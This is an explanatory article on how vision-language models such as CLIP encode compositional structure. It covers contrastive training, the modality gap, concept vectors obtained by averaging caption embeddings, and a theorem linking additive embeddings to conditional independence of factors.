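# Compositional structure in vision-language models and interpretable measures of conceptual similarity

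## What is a vision-language embedding, and what would make it compositional?

A vision-language model is a neural network, or a pair of them, that learns from images together with text. In the models that matter most here, an image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training pushes the two lists to be similar when the picture and the sentence match. Each list, called an embedding, is a vector, so one can add two embeddings or measure the angle between them. The best-known model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021).

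An embedding is hard to read because no single number in it obviously stands for "red" or "car". But the embedding of "a red car" may be roughly the sum of one vector for red and one for car. Whether it is depends on training.

### Contrastive training

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried to train a model to predict the exact caption of each image. Because an image has many acceptable captions, this model learned to recognise object categories three times more slowly than one that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. They then switched to the still easier task of matching the images in a batch to their texts, which improved efficiency by another factor of four.

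Each training step takes N pairs, with N = 32,768 in CLIP. The encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, all rescaled to length 1. The score of an image and a text is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length 1 it equals the dot product: multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results. A batch therefore yields N² scores, of which N belong to real pairs. For image vector $x_i$ and its true caption $y_i$, the model's probability of picking the right caption is

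$$P_i = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The loss is −log $P_i$ averaged over the batch, then averaged with the same quantity computed for matching each text to its image. Lowering it pulls real pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, which is why it is called "contrastive". The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP learns τ during training, ending at about 0.01. At that value, a caption with a cosine similarity 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times more probable.

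Nothing in this loss refers to colours, objects or any other part of a scene. It compares whole images with whole texts.

### Sentences as classifiers

An ordinary image classifier needs a fixed list of categories and many labelled examples of each. With CLIP, one writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", embeds the sentences, and assigns each image to the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. In effect, the text encoder produces the weights of a linear classifier from these sentences. This method is called zero-shot classification and needs no further training. The best CLIP model used it to reach 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. That matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

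The wording of the sentence, or prompt, affects accuracy. ImageNet has separate categories for construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. In a collection of pet photographs, "boxer" means a dog, but a text encoder given only the word could encode it as the athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to the prompt helped. So did the template "A photo of a {label}.", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the label alone. Radford and colleagues gained another 3.5 points by embedding 80 prompts for each category, including some that described the object as big or small, and averaging the vectors. They presented this as a way to improve accuracy and drew no conclusion about meaning, but the result suggests that averaging over many contexts gives a better vector for what the contexts have in common.

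Newer models still build on CLIP's design, though CLIP itself is now old. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe a successor from Google DeepMind that is trained to classify each image-text pair in a batch separately as a match or not, instead of picking the matching text for each image from all the texts in the batch. It is also trained on other tasks, including captioning. With image encoders of the same size and the same image resolution, SigLIP 2 scores 78.2% on ImageNet against CLIP's 68.3%, and its largest version reaches 85.0%. Encoders of this family also process images for chatbots that accept pictures. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, connected 70 vision encoders to each of three small language models and tested the resulting 210 systems on eleven benchmarks.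 SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP, another descendant of CLIP, took most of the top places.

*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that the most useful visual features for many tasks are in the middle layers of its contrastive model, not at the output. The paper studies performance rather than concepts, but structure missing from a model's final vector may likewise still exist in earlier layers, and this caution applies to everything that follows about embeddings.

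### Factors, values and the saving in labels

A factor is a property that varies, such as colour or object type. A concept value is one setting of a factor, such as "red" for colour or "car" for object type. A representation is compositional if its parts and the way they combine determine the whole. The simplest way to combine the parts of an embedding is to add them. The embedding of "a red car" would then be the sum of a vector for "red", a vector for "car" and a mean vector shared by all the phrases.

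The attraction is partly economy. MIT-States, a collection of photographs with labels such as "rusty bike", has 115 attributes and 245 objects, which makes 28,175 possible pairs. A zero-shot classifier that treats each pair as a category of its own must embed 28,175 captions and compare each image with all of them. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, point out that if the embeddings are sums, 360 vectors are enough, one for each attribute and one for each object. The reason is that the dot product distributes over addition:

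$$x \cdot (u_{\text{rusty}} + u_{\text{bike}}) = x \cdot u_{\text{rusty}} + x \cdot u_{\text{bike}}$$

A pair's score is the sum of its two parts' scores, and the shared mean can be ignored when comparing pairs because it adds the same amount to each. Each new factor increases the number of vectors saved. Adding ten kinds of background would raise the number of combinations from 28,175 to 281,750, but the number of parts only from 360 to 370. A sum also assigns a vector to combinations that nobody has photographed.

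A plain sum of parts can't show which attribute belongs to which object. "A red car and a blue house" and "a blue car and a red house" have the same four parts (red, car, blue and house), so their sums are identical. Matching each attribute to its object is called binding, and vision-language models often get it wrong.

### The trouble with "green house"

In "green bike", "green car" and "green chair", the word "green" adds much the same meaning each time. In "green house" it may not, since a greenhouse is a glass building for plants and need not be green. Modern text encoders are contextual, meaning that each word in a sentence can change what the others contribute to the final vector. Trager and colleagues gave the prompt "a photo of a green house" to Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text embeddings, and found that "house" had changed the meaning of "green" in the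 pictures. When they replaced the embedding with a sum of vectors, using a vector for "green" averaged over several objects, the program drew green-coloured houses.

Contextuality is useful because it lets a text encoder represent "boxer" as a dog when the prompt reads "a boxer, a type of pet". But words also need to keep some stable meaning from one sentence to the next. Trager and colleagues describe these two demands as being in tension, since compositionality requires some independence from context while contextuality allows any amount of dependence. We should therefore not expect a contextual encoder's embeddings to be exact sums, and it makes more sense to measure how large the error is and for which phrases.

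### From single words to sentences and images

The idea that meanings might add up is older than CLIP. Word2vec and GloVe, two earlier methods, gave each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word stood in. Researchers noticed that differences between these vectors tended to repeat. The step from "man" to "king" was close to the step from "woman" to "queen", so that

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

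The vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form an approximate parallelogram. The words vary in two factors, sex and royalty, and changing one factor moves the vector in about the same direction and by about the same amount whatever the value of the other. Several theorists have proposed explanations for this pattern, and others have pointed out that such analogies hold only roughly and not for every relation.

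Sentence embeddings were not guaranteed to have the parallelogram structure found in word2vec. A word2vec vocabulary is a finite list with one vector per entry, whereas a contextual encoder computes a new vector for any string it receives. Four arbitrary points in a space of several hundred dimensions will almost never form a parallelogram. Trager and colleagues (2023) knew of no earlier study of such additive structure in the embeddings of contextual language models, but they found traces of it in CLIP. When they projected the text embeddings of "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" into three dimensions, the edges of the resulting figure were roughly parallel. These strings share no words, so repeated wording cannot be the cause. Six projected points are weak evidence, though, and measuring the fit properly takes more work.

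The case was weaker still for images, because a photograph is not divided into words. But results from models that had never linked pictures to text were somewhat encouraging. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, compared vision models and language models that had been trained separately. For each concept, they averaged the vectors of many photographs and, separately, those of many Wikipedia sentences. They used known pairs to fit a rotation from the image vectors to the word vectors, then tested it on held-out concepts. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can succeed only if the two sets of concepts already have a similar arrangement. With the best models, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059 candidates, for about 64% of concepts, while the baselines stayed below 1%. The match is coarse, since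 the right word was among the ten nearest for at most about one in five concepts. But it suggests that some of the geometry of concepts comes from the world that both kinds of data describe.

### The gap between images and texts

CLIP keeps images and texts apart, even though it trains its two encoders together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 captioned photographs from the MS-COCO collection and found the images in one region and the captions in another. The embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart. This separation is called the modality gap, where a modality is a kind of input, such as image or text. Newer models have it too. On the same collection, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured a gap of 0.82 for CLIP and 1.05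 for SigLIP 2.

The gap is odd, because the contrastive loss is lowest when every image lands exactly on its caption. It can persist because adding the same vector $c$ to every caption can leave the loss almost unchanged. The score of image $x$ with caption $y_j$ becomes $x \cdot y_j + x \cdot c$, and since the second term is the same for all captions, the probabilities for matching an image to its caption don't change. The probabilities for matching a caption to its image don't change either, provided that all images have the same component along $c$. (Rescaling the shifted vectors to length 1 makes this approximate.) Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that under certain conditions training leads to this arrangement. Training first removes the variation within each group along the line between the two groups, then matches images to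 captions in the remaining directions. This leaves a constant gap perpendicular to the directions in which the embeddings vary.

It is less clear how the gap begins. Liang and colleagues attributed it to the encoders' random starting weights. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, two such encoders produce different cones, and training preserves the distance between them. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested this by giving two image encoders identical starting weights and training them on handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors overlapped at first but separated immediately when the temperature was low. So a gap can form without separate starting cones, at least in a small model, although they may well contribute to the gap in CLIP.

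Researchers also disagree about whether to close the gap. Liang and colleagues improved some zero-shot results by widening it. Chowers and colleagues shifted one group of embeddings towards the mean of the other, which made the models' answers more stable under small disturbances without reducing accuracy. Dhimoïla and colleagues object that such a shift leaves the two groups distinguishable. They closed the gap almost completely by removing learned concepts that respond only to images or only to texts, with little loss in retrieval performance. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (September 2026) cites several earlier findings that a smaller gap does not reliably improve performance.

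A vector for "red" taken from captions may carry an offset that marks it as text, so adding it to an image embedding can produce a point where no image lies. Using the difference between two caption embeddings is safer, because the subtraction cancels whatever all captions share. Trager and colleagues suggest treating modality as one more factor, with the two values "image" and "text".

### Two questions about concepts

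It is still unclear whether embeddings are built from concepts. A few parallelograms among embeddings are not enough to show that this holds for ordinary sentences in general. They are even weaker evidence for photographs, where an attribute could belong to any of several objects.

Similarity scores are also hard to interpret. If a model gives two photographs a cosine similarity of 0.8, the number does not show whether they share a subject, a colour scheme or a camera angle, so a person who disagrees with the score has no explanation to dispute. If embeddings are sums of concept vectors, one could try to trace the score back to individual concepts. Another approach does not use cosine similarity and instead measures how long a description has to be before it tells the two photographs apart.

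## How can a text embedding be split into concept vectors?

A text encoder returns a single vector for "a red car", and no part of it is marked as coming from "red". Comparing that vector with the ones for "a blue car", "a red house" and "a blue house" can reveal the part associated with the colour. Trager and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method. They choose a few factors, write a phrase for every combination of concept values, embed all the phrases, and find the concept vectors whose sums best approximate the embeddings. The method requires no training or images, and the calculation uses only averages.

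### When a set of embeddings is a set of sums

Suppose there are $k$ factors, and factor $i$ has $n_i$ concept values. A combination $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_k)$ takes one value from each factor, for instance (red, car), and $u_z$ is the embedding of the phrase for it. The embeddings are decomposable if every concept value has a vector of its own such that

$$u_z = u_{z_1} + \ldots + u_{z_k}$$

for all combinations at once. The last condition does the work, because any single vector is the sum of two others in endless ways. Here the same vector for "red" has to fit "red car", "red house" and every other red thing in the grid. Trager and colleagues call the concept vectors "ideal words", and the published version of their paper calls a decomposable set "linearly factored".

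One can test whether a set of embeddings is decomposable without knowing the concept vectors. A set is decomposable exactly when the difference between two embeddings does not depend on the values that the two phrases share. For example, "red car" minus "blue car" must equal "red house" minus "blue house". If each embedding is a sum of concept vectors, the shared vectors cancel in the difference. Conversely, suppose a given change to one factor always adds the same vector, whatever the other factors are. Any phrase can be reached from "red car" by changing one factor at a time, so its embedding equals that of "red car" plus one fixed vector per factor, which is a sum of the required kind. With two factors of two values each, the condition is that the four embeddings form a parallelogram, as in the word analogy with "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". Decomposability extends such analogies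 to any number of factors and values.

It is a demanding condition. A decomposable set spans at most

$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} (n_i - 1)$$

dimensions. For the 28,175 attribute-object pairs of MIT-States, the bound is 1 + 114 + 244 = 359. The CLIP model in these experiments produces vectors of 768 numbers, and 28,175 arbitrary vectors would fill all 768 dimensions. So an arbitrary set of embeddings will not be decomposable, and if CLIP's are even approximately so, that calls for an explanation.

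For small grids, the bound is low enough that the structure can be plotted. Three colours and two objects give at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 dimensions, one of which belongs to the mean. In a plot of the other three, a decomposable set forms a triangular prism with parallel edges. Trager and colleagues plotted "a photo of a {red, blue, pink} {car, house}" this way and found roughly parallel edges. A grid of {big, small}, {cat, dog} and {eating, drinking} gave a slightly crooked box.

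### Fixing the zero point

The definition doesn't determine the concept vectors uniquely, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every object leaves every sum unchanged. The vector for "red" therefore means nothing by itself, since the definition would allow almost any other vector in its place.

The remedy is to take out the mean $u_0$ of the whole set and to require that the vectors of each factor add up to zero:

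$$u_z = u_0 + u_{z_1} + \ldots + u_{z_k}, \qquad \sum_{z_i} u_{z_i} = 0 \text{ for each factor } i$$

For a decomposable set, exactly one choice of vectors satisfies these conditions. The conditions also explain the bound on dimensions. The mean contributes one dimension, and each factor contributes one fewer than its number of values, because its last vector can be computed from the others.

Making the concept vectors unique also makes them relative to the grid. If red and blue are the only colours, their vectors are exact opposites, and "red" means "red rather than blue". In a grid of red, pink and orange, "red" gets a different vector. Trager and colleagues accept this, and point out that the zero vector of CLIP's text space is not the embedding of an empty string and has no special meaning. They suggest thinking of meanings as points in a space without a natural origin, where concept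 vectors describe steps from a reference point that may change with the context.

The centred vectors also differ from the embeddings of actual words. In the grid of sex and royalty, the word "man" stands for male and not royal, so its embedding is the mean plus the vectors for "male" and "not royal". The vector for "male" may not match the embedding of any English word.

Decomposability can also be described in terms of transformations. Swapping "red" and "blue" in every phrase of the grid rearranges the phrases. If the embeddings are decomposable and span as many dimensions as the bound allows, a single linear transformation of the embedding space rearranges the embeddings in the same way and leaves the object part unchanged. Earlier work proposed much the same property as a definition of "disentangled" representations, and Trager and colleagues prove that the two notions are equivalent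 for grids like these.

### Why averages are enough

Real embeddings will not pass the difference test exactly, so the practical question is which decomposable set lies closest to them. Measured by the mean squared distance, the answer is

$$u_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} u_z, \qquad u_{z_i} = \frac{n_i}{N}\sum_{z' :\, z'_i = z_i} u_{z'} \; - \; u_0$$

where $N = n_1 \cdots n_k$ is the number of phrases. To get the vector for "red", average the embeddings of all the phrases that contain "red", then subtract the average of all the phrases. Every object occurs equally often among the red phrases, so the object vectors, which sum to zero, cancel out. The proof takes the derivative of the squared error with respect to each vector and sets it to zero.

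Statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call analysis of variance. In their terms, the concept vectors would be "main effects" and the residual an "interaction", meaning whatever the combination contributes beyond its parts. For "green house", the interaction would include the meaning "greenhouse".

To compute the 360 concept vectors for MIT-States, one must first embed all 28,175 captions, including the absurd ones, so the saving comes only later, when comparing images with labels. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, but Trager and colleagues do not rescale the concept vectors or their sums. They argue that length has no meaning in the probabilities CLIP assigns, because one could apply an invertible transformation to all the text vectors and compensate for it in the image vectors without changing any score.

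### A small example

Suppose an encoder produced vectors of only two numbers, and gave these four phrases the embeddings in the second column.

| Phrase | Embedding | Sum of mean and concept vectors | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car | (4, 3) | (4, 4) | (0, −1) |
| red house | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| blue car | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| blue house | (0, −3) | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |

The mean of the four embeddings is (2, 1). The two red phrases average (4, 2), and subtracting the mean gives (2, 1) as the vector for "red", which happens to equal the mean. The same steps give (−2, −1) for "blue", (0, 2) for "car" and (0, −2) for "house". Adding the mean and the vectors for "red" and "car" gives (2, 1) + (2, 1) + (0, 2) = (4, 4), while the true embedding of "red car" is (4, 3).

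Each residual has length 1, so the mean squared residual is 1. The total variance is the mean squared distance of the embeddings from their own mean, which is (8 + 4 + 8 + 20) / 4 = 10. Colour accounts for 5 of this, object for 4 and the residual for 1, so the sums explain 90% of the variance.

The embeddings still fail the difference test, because changing blue to red adds (4, 0) to a car but (4, 4) to a house. The first number changes by the same amount for both objects, but the second changes with colour only when the object is a house. The second number in the vector for "red" is therefore a compromise that is right for neither object. A high explained share can hide this kind of failure, particularly if it affects only a few combinations in a large grid.

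Sometimes one object matters more than the others. The method therefore allows weights: each concept value gets a positive weight $\alpha_{z_i}$, the weights within a factor sum to 1, and a phrase counts in proportion to the product $\beta_z$ of the weights of its values. The best vectors are then weighted averages:

$$u_0 = \sum_z \beta_z u_z, \qquad u_{z_i} = \frac{1}{\alpha_{z_i}} \sum_{z' :\, z'_i = z_i} \beta_{z'} u_{z'} \; - \; u_0$$

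In the example, shifting nearly all the weight from "car" to "house" changes the vector for "red" from (2, 1) to (2, 2). The error for each house falls to zero, and the error for each car rises from 1 to 2.

### How closely CLIP's captions fit

Trager and colleagues ran their experiments on a publicly available CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 image encoder. Besides MIT-States, they used UT-Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs with 12 shoe types and 16 attributes, for a total of 192 pairs.

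In a March 2023 draft of the paper, Trager and colleagues compared each caption's embedding with the sum of its concept vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 on MIT-States and 0.98 on UT-Zappos. These numbers overstate how well the method works, because CLIP's caption embeddings all resemble one another. When the researchers shuffled the captions over the grid before averaging, which destroys any real factors, the similarities were still 0.79 and 0.84. On a stricter measure, the caption nearest to the sum was the correct one for 98% of the pairs on MIT-States and all of them on UT-Zappos. After shuffling, these figures fell to 0% and 5%.

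Embedding the words separately and averaging them, a more obvious way to get parts, did much worse. It found the right caption for only about half of the pairs in each collection. For example, the average of "a person", "drinking" and "an apple" lay closer to "a person eating an apple" than to "a person drinking an apple", and the average of "a fun" and "rainy morning" landed nearest "not a great rainy morning". Sums of concept vectors reproduced even odd captions such as "a person drinking an apple", because the vector for "drinking" came from phrases in which people drank apples as well as tea.

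Averaging over phrases also gives each factor's vectors an appropriate size. One of the draft's examples was a grid of 36 captions, such as "photo of a small blue boat", with four factors: the opening words, size, colour and vehicle. The vectors for "picture of a" and "photo of a" were far smaller than those for colours and vehicles (0.01 against 0.13 and 0.11), which is appropriate because the choice of opening phrase makes little difference. Averaging separately embedded words does not make this adjustment. The bound on dimensions allows this grid six dimensions besides the mean, and the six directions of greatest variation accounted for more than 94% of the embeddings' variance.

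To check whether the vectors had kept their meaning, the researchers looked up the words with the nearest embeddings. For "red" these were "red" and "redcoat", and for "boat" they were "boat" and "sailboat". The vector for "small" was less successful. Its nearest words were "portulaca", "juvenile" and "spleenwort", and two of these are plants. "Picture of a" returned "denmark", "hypocritic" and "complaisant", presumably because its vector is so short that its direction has no clear meaning.

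### Classifying photographs with the parts

So far this involves only text. Trager and colleagues also classified the test images of both collections, 12,995 for MIT-States and 2,914 for UT-Zappos, in three ways. The first compares each image with the full caption of every pair ("image of a rusty bike"). The second uses separate captions for the attribute ("image of a rusty object") and the object ("image of a bike"). The third uses the concept vectors. A pair's score is then the sum of its attribute and object scores, so the best pair combines the highest-scoring attribute with the highest-scoring object.

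| | Pair correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, full captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States, separate captions | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States, concept vectors | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT-Zappos, full captions | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT-Zappos, separate captions | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT-Zappos, concept vectors | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

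The accuracies are low partly because the classifier had to choose among all possible pairs, and only a small fraction of them occur in the test images.

Concept vectors outperform separately embedded words on every measure. More surprisingly, on MIT-States they also outperform the full captions they came from. Averaging discards each caption's residual, so on this collection the residuals must have hurt performance more than they helped. This is probably because most of the 28,175 captions describe things nobody photographs, and with so many candidates, a meaningless caption sometimes scores highest by chance. Radford and colleagues had earlier seen a similar benefit from averaging 80 prompts per category.

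On UT-Zappos, the full captions still had higher pair accuracy than the sums (12.4% to 10.8%) and slightly higher object accuracy. This dataset has only 192 candidate pairs, and the combination of material and shoe type may carry information that a sum loses. The sums are therefore a good approximation for this purpose, but whether the lost information matters depends on the dataset.

### Averaging out a bias

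If an embedding is a sum, one can remove an unwanted factor by averaging over it. Trager and colleagues tried this on two standard tests of bias. In Waterbirds, the classifier must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds without relying on the background, which is either land or water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it must distinguish blond from dark hair without relying on the person's sex. Each test has four groups of images, such as waterbirds on land. The two measures of performance are the accuracy in the worst group and how far it lies below the average.

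For Waterbirds, the researchers started with one sentence for each class, "This is a picture of a waterbird" and "This is a picture of a landbird". They put each of eight background sentences in front of it, four about land (such as a forest) and four about water (such as an ocean or a port), then embedded the eight versions and averaged the embeddings. In a decomposable set, land and water would make the same contribution to both class averages, so they could not affect which class was chosen. For CelebA, the researchers did the same with six sentences such as "A photo of a man".

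| | CelebA: worst group | Average | Gap | Waterbirds: worst group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain class sentences | 72.8 | 87.6 | 14.9 | 45.3 | 84.4 | 39.1 |
| Orth-Proj | 71.1 | 87.0 | 15.9 | 61.4 | 86.4 | 25.0 |
| Orth-Cali | 76.1 | 86.2 | 10.1 | 68.8 | 84.5 | 15.7 |
| Averaged sentences | 83.9 | 85.5 | 1.6 | 64.6 | 88.0 | 23.3 |

Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali are two versions of a rival method. The first removes from the class vectors every component in the space spanned by the misleading sentences. The second also adjusts this projection so that certain pairs of sentences end up close together. On CelebA, plain averaging did far better than either. It cut the gap from 14.9 points to 1.6 but lowered average accuracy by about two points. On Waterbirds, it gave the highest average accuracy, but Orth-Cali had higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap.

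Averaging sentences changes only the text vectors. The embedding of a photograph of a duck in a forest still encodes the forest, and someone has to know in advance that the background is the problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) averages image embeddings instead. The method pastes an object onto many random backgrounds, averages the resulting embeddings, and trains the image encoder to map the object to that average regardless of background. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeds 90%, even when the training data contain no bird on the "wrong" background. That is well above anything in the table, but the comparison is uneven because this method retrains the encoder, while averaging sentences takes almost no compute.

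### Finding one particular shirt

One task built on DeepFashion2, a collection of clothing photographs, is to find a picture of a specific garment in a specific setting. A query might be "a person wearing [this shirt] sitting on a couch", with five example photographs to show which shirt is meant. Trager and colleagues used 50 garments and 221 test images, and averaged the results over five random choices of examples. Each query scores 1 if the right image is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the average of these scores is called the mean reciprocal rank. The figures below are in hundredths.

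Their recipe starts from the text embedding of the sentence with an ordinary "shirt", subtracts the average embedding of photographs of shirts in general, and adds the average embedding of the five photographs:

$$u(\text{this shirt, couch}) \approx u(\text{a shirt, couch}) - \bar v(\text{shirts}) + \bar v(\text{this shirt})$$

Here $u$ stands for text embeddings and $\bar v$ for averages of image embeddings. The recipe relies on the difference test because it assumes that replacing "a shirt" with "this shirt" moves the embedding by the same amount whether the shirt is on a couch or anywhere else.

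It scored 37.0. The best earlier method, PALAVRA, which trains a new word for each garment, had scored 28.4, and the text alone scored 17.6. Most of the gain comes from the subtraction. Without it, the score drops to 22.1, close to the 21.7 of an older baseline that averages the text embedding with the embedding of the examples. This is expected given the modality gap, because subtracting the average of other photographs cancels the offset between images and texts, along with whatever all shirts have in common.

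### Pictures made from sums

Stable Diffusion can be used to visualise what a sum of concept vectors contains. For the "green house" pictures, in which such a sum produced green-coloured houses instead of greenhouses, Trager and colleagues used a grid of five colours and four objects and computed the vector for "green" over all four objects. The method also worked with other colours, and with bikes in place of houses. The researchers did not select the best pictures. These images are limited evidence about CLIP's embeddings, because Stable Diffusion takes in a vector for every token of the prompt, from before the encoder's last step. The researchers therefore summed these lists of vectors, rather than the single vectors used for classification.

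Changing the weights tests this explanation. Computing "green" from "green house" alone and then amplifying it made the pictures look more and more like greenhouses. The ordinary average over all objects makes "green" a colour because that is what the word contributes to most of them.

Trager and colleagues also computed concept vectors from a separate grid of white, pink, orange and black chairs, wallets, shirts and pens. They could combine colours from one grid with objects from the other, though they doubled the object vectors to keep the objects in the centre of the picture. In the draft they used the vectors to correct a stereotype. The prompt for a male house cleaner had produced men with no sign of cleaning, so they amplified the occupation vector to make the generator account for it. Reversing the vector for sex turned men into women and women into men, and left most of the rest of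 the picture unchanged.

The method reached its limit with a third factor, the setting. It worked for "on the beach" and "on a street" but did not produce good pictures for "underwater" or "in a volcano". The paper doesn't explain why, but being underwater changes the light, the colours and what a bike could plausibly be doing, so adding one fixed vector is unlikely to capture it.

### Idioms and an untrained encoder

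If contextual meaning makes the sums less accurate, they should fit idioms worst, because an idiom has a fixed meaning of its own. Trager and colleagues compared grids containing idioms, such as "cold shoulder", "big apple" and "black friday", with similar grids of ordinary phrases. The idioms left larger residuals.

A second comparison, which repeats the calculation with an untrained text encoder whose weights are random, is harder to interpret. The table gives the mean squared distances, as printed in the paper's appendix, from each caption's embedding to the sum of its concept vectors, to the average of its separately embedded words, and to the embeddings of the other captions.

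| | To the sum of concept vectors | To the average of embedded words | Between captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, trained encoder | 0.23 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.13 |
| UT-Zappos, trained encoder | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.18 |
| MIT-States, random encoder | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| UT-Zappos, random encoder | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.05 |

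These figures can't be read as shares of variance explained, like the 90% in the small example, because the last row would then give a negative share, which is impossible for a best approximation. The random encoder's residuals are smaller in absolute terms, partly because its captions lie much closer together. But the draft's other measure also favors the random encoder, for which the caption nearest to the sum was the right one every time in both collections.

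A good fit does not by itself show that an encoder has learned any concepts. "Red car" and "red house" share a word, so an encoder that barely mixes its words will give them a shared component even if it hasn't learned the concept of red. Trager and colleagues suggest that an encoder with random weights does this because all the words in a phrase have about equal influence on its output and affect one another very little. They suggest that training gradually entangles the words, because context helps to predict which image belongs to a caption, but they say they don't understand the effect well. The entangling may be limited, since Zaazou and Thomas report that the text encoders of trained vision-language models still behave much like a "bag of words", a model that adds up words without regard to their order.

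The trained encoder differs from the random one in how it treats phrases that share a meaning but no words. When Trager and colleagues replotted the six words from "king" to "girl" with the random encoder, the roughly parallel edges disappeared, as did those for countries and their capitals. The random encoder also kept "a photo of a" and "a picture of a" well apart, while the trained encoder placed them almost together. Training thus seems to make the sums that come from repeated words less exact while creating new sums that follow meaning. The evidence for the new sums is a handful of plots, and it would be stronger with a reason to expect such sums from the contrastive loss. Trager and colleagues propose one in terms of probabilities.

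## Why would training produce linear structure?

The contrastive loss doesn't refer to colours or objects, so something else must explain why caption embeddings would be sums. The structure may come from the data. Trager and colleagues prove that caption embeddings are sums if the model's probabilities treat colour, object and the other factors as independent given the image. The structure may also come from the need to handle new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove under strict conditions that image embeddings must be sums if classifiers are to work reliably on combinations missing from their training data.

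### Factors that are independent given the image

Let $u_z$ be the embedding of the caption for a combination $z$, and $v$ the embedding of an image, with the temperature absorbed into the vectors. CLIP's probability for a caption given an image is proportional to $\exp(u_z \cdot v)$, and so is its probability for an image given a caption. Only one joint distribution fits both:

$$\log p(z, v) = u_z \cdot v + c$$

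The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem is that a set of caption embeddings is decomposable exactly when the factors are conditionally independent given any image, which means

$$p(z_1, \ldots, z_k \mid v) = p(z_1 \mid v) \cdots p(z_k \mid v)$$

where the probabilities cover only the captions in the grid. For someone who has seen the image, learning the colour would then give no further information about the object.

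The proof is short. If $u_z$ is a sum, the exponential turns it into a product:

$$\exp(u_z \cdot v) = \exp(u_0 \cdot v)\,\exp(u_{z_1} \cdot v) \cdots \exp(u_{z_k} \cdot v)$$

The term with $u_0$ is the same for every caption, and each other term depends on only one factor. Rescaling each of these other terms to sum to 1 over the values of its factor gives the independent probabilities.

Conversely, suppose the factors are independent. The score of "red car" minus the score of "blue car" is then $\log p(\text{red} \mid v) - \log p(\text{blue} \mid v)$. This doesn't depend on the object, so it is also the difference between "red house" and "blue house". For every image, therefore,

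$$(u_{\text{red car}} - u_{\text{blue car}} - u_{\text{red house}} + u_{\text{blue house}}) \cdot v = 0$$

If the image embeddings span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the bracket must be zero and the embeddings pass the difference test. If the image embeddings don't span the space, a residual can remain, but only in directions that affect no score.

Colour and object can meet this condition even if they are related in the world. Most fire engines are red, but a clear photograph of one shows both the colour and the object, so knowing either adds no information about the other. Independence fails when several captions fit the image and the right colour depends on the object. A photograph of a red car beside a blue house fits "a red car" and "a blue house" well but "a blue car" badly, so colour and object are still linked once the image is known.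 A model that scores such captions correctly can't have embeddings that are exact sums.

The theorem also concerns the model's own distribution. After training, that distribution should resemble the data distribution, but it can't match it exactly because a few hundred dimensions are too few to encode an arbitrary table of probabilities for millions of images and captions.

### When independence is only approximate

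Exact independence is too much to expect, so Trager and colleagues consider two weaker conditions. A distribution is "mode-disentangled" at an image if the most likely value of each factor is the same whatever values the other factors take. It is "order-disentangled" if the same is true of the full ranking of each factor's values by likelihood. Independence implies order-disentanglement, which implies mode-disentanglement. The two weaker conditions are equivalent when every factor has two values.

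The earlier example with vectors of two numbers shows the difference. Its embeddings were (4, 3) for "red car", (4, 1) for "red house", (0, 3) for "blue car" and (0, −3) for "blue house", and the sums differed slightly from these embeddings. The table gives each embedding's score with two invented images.

| | Image (0.3, 0.5): embedding | Image (0.3, 0.5): sum | Image (0.3, −0.5): embedding | Image (0.3, −0.5): sum |
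|---|---|---|---|---|
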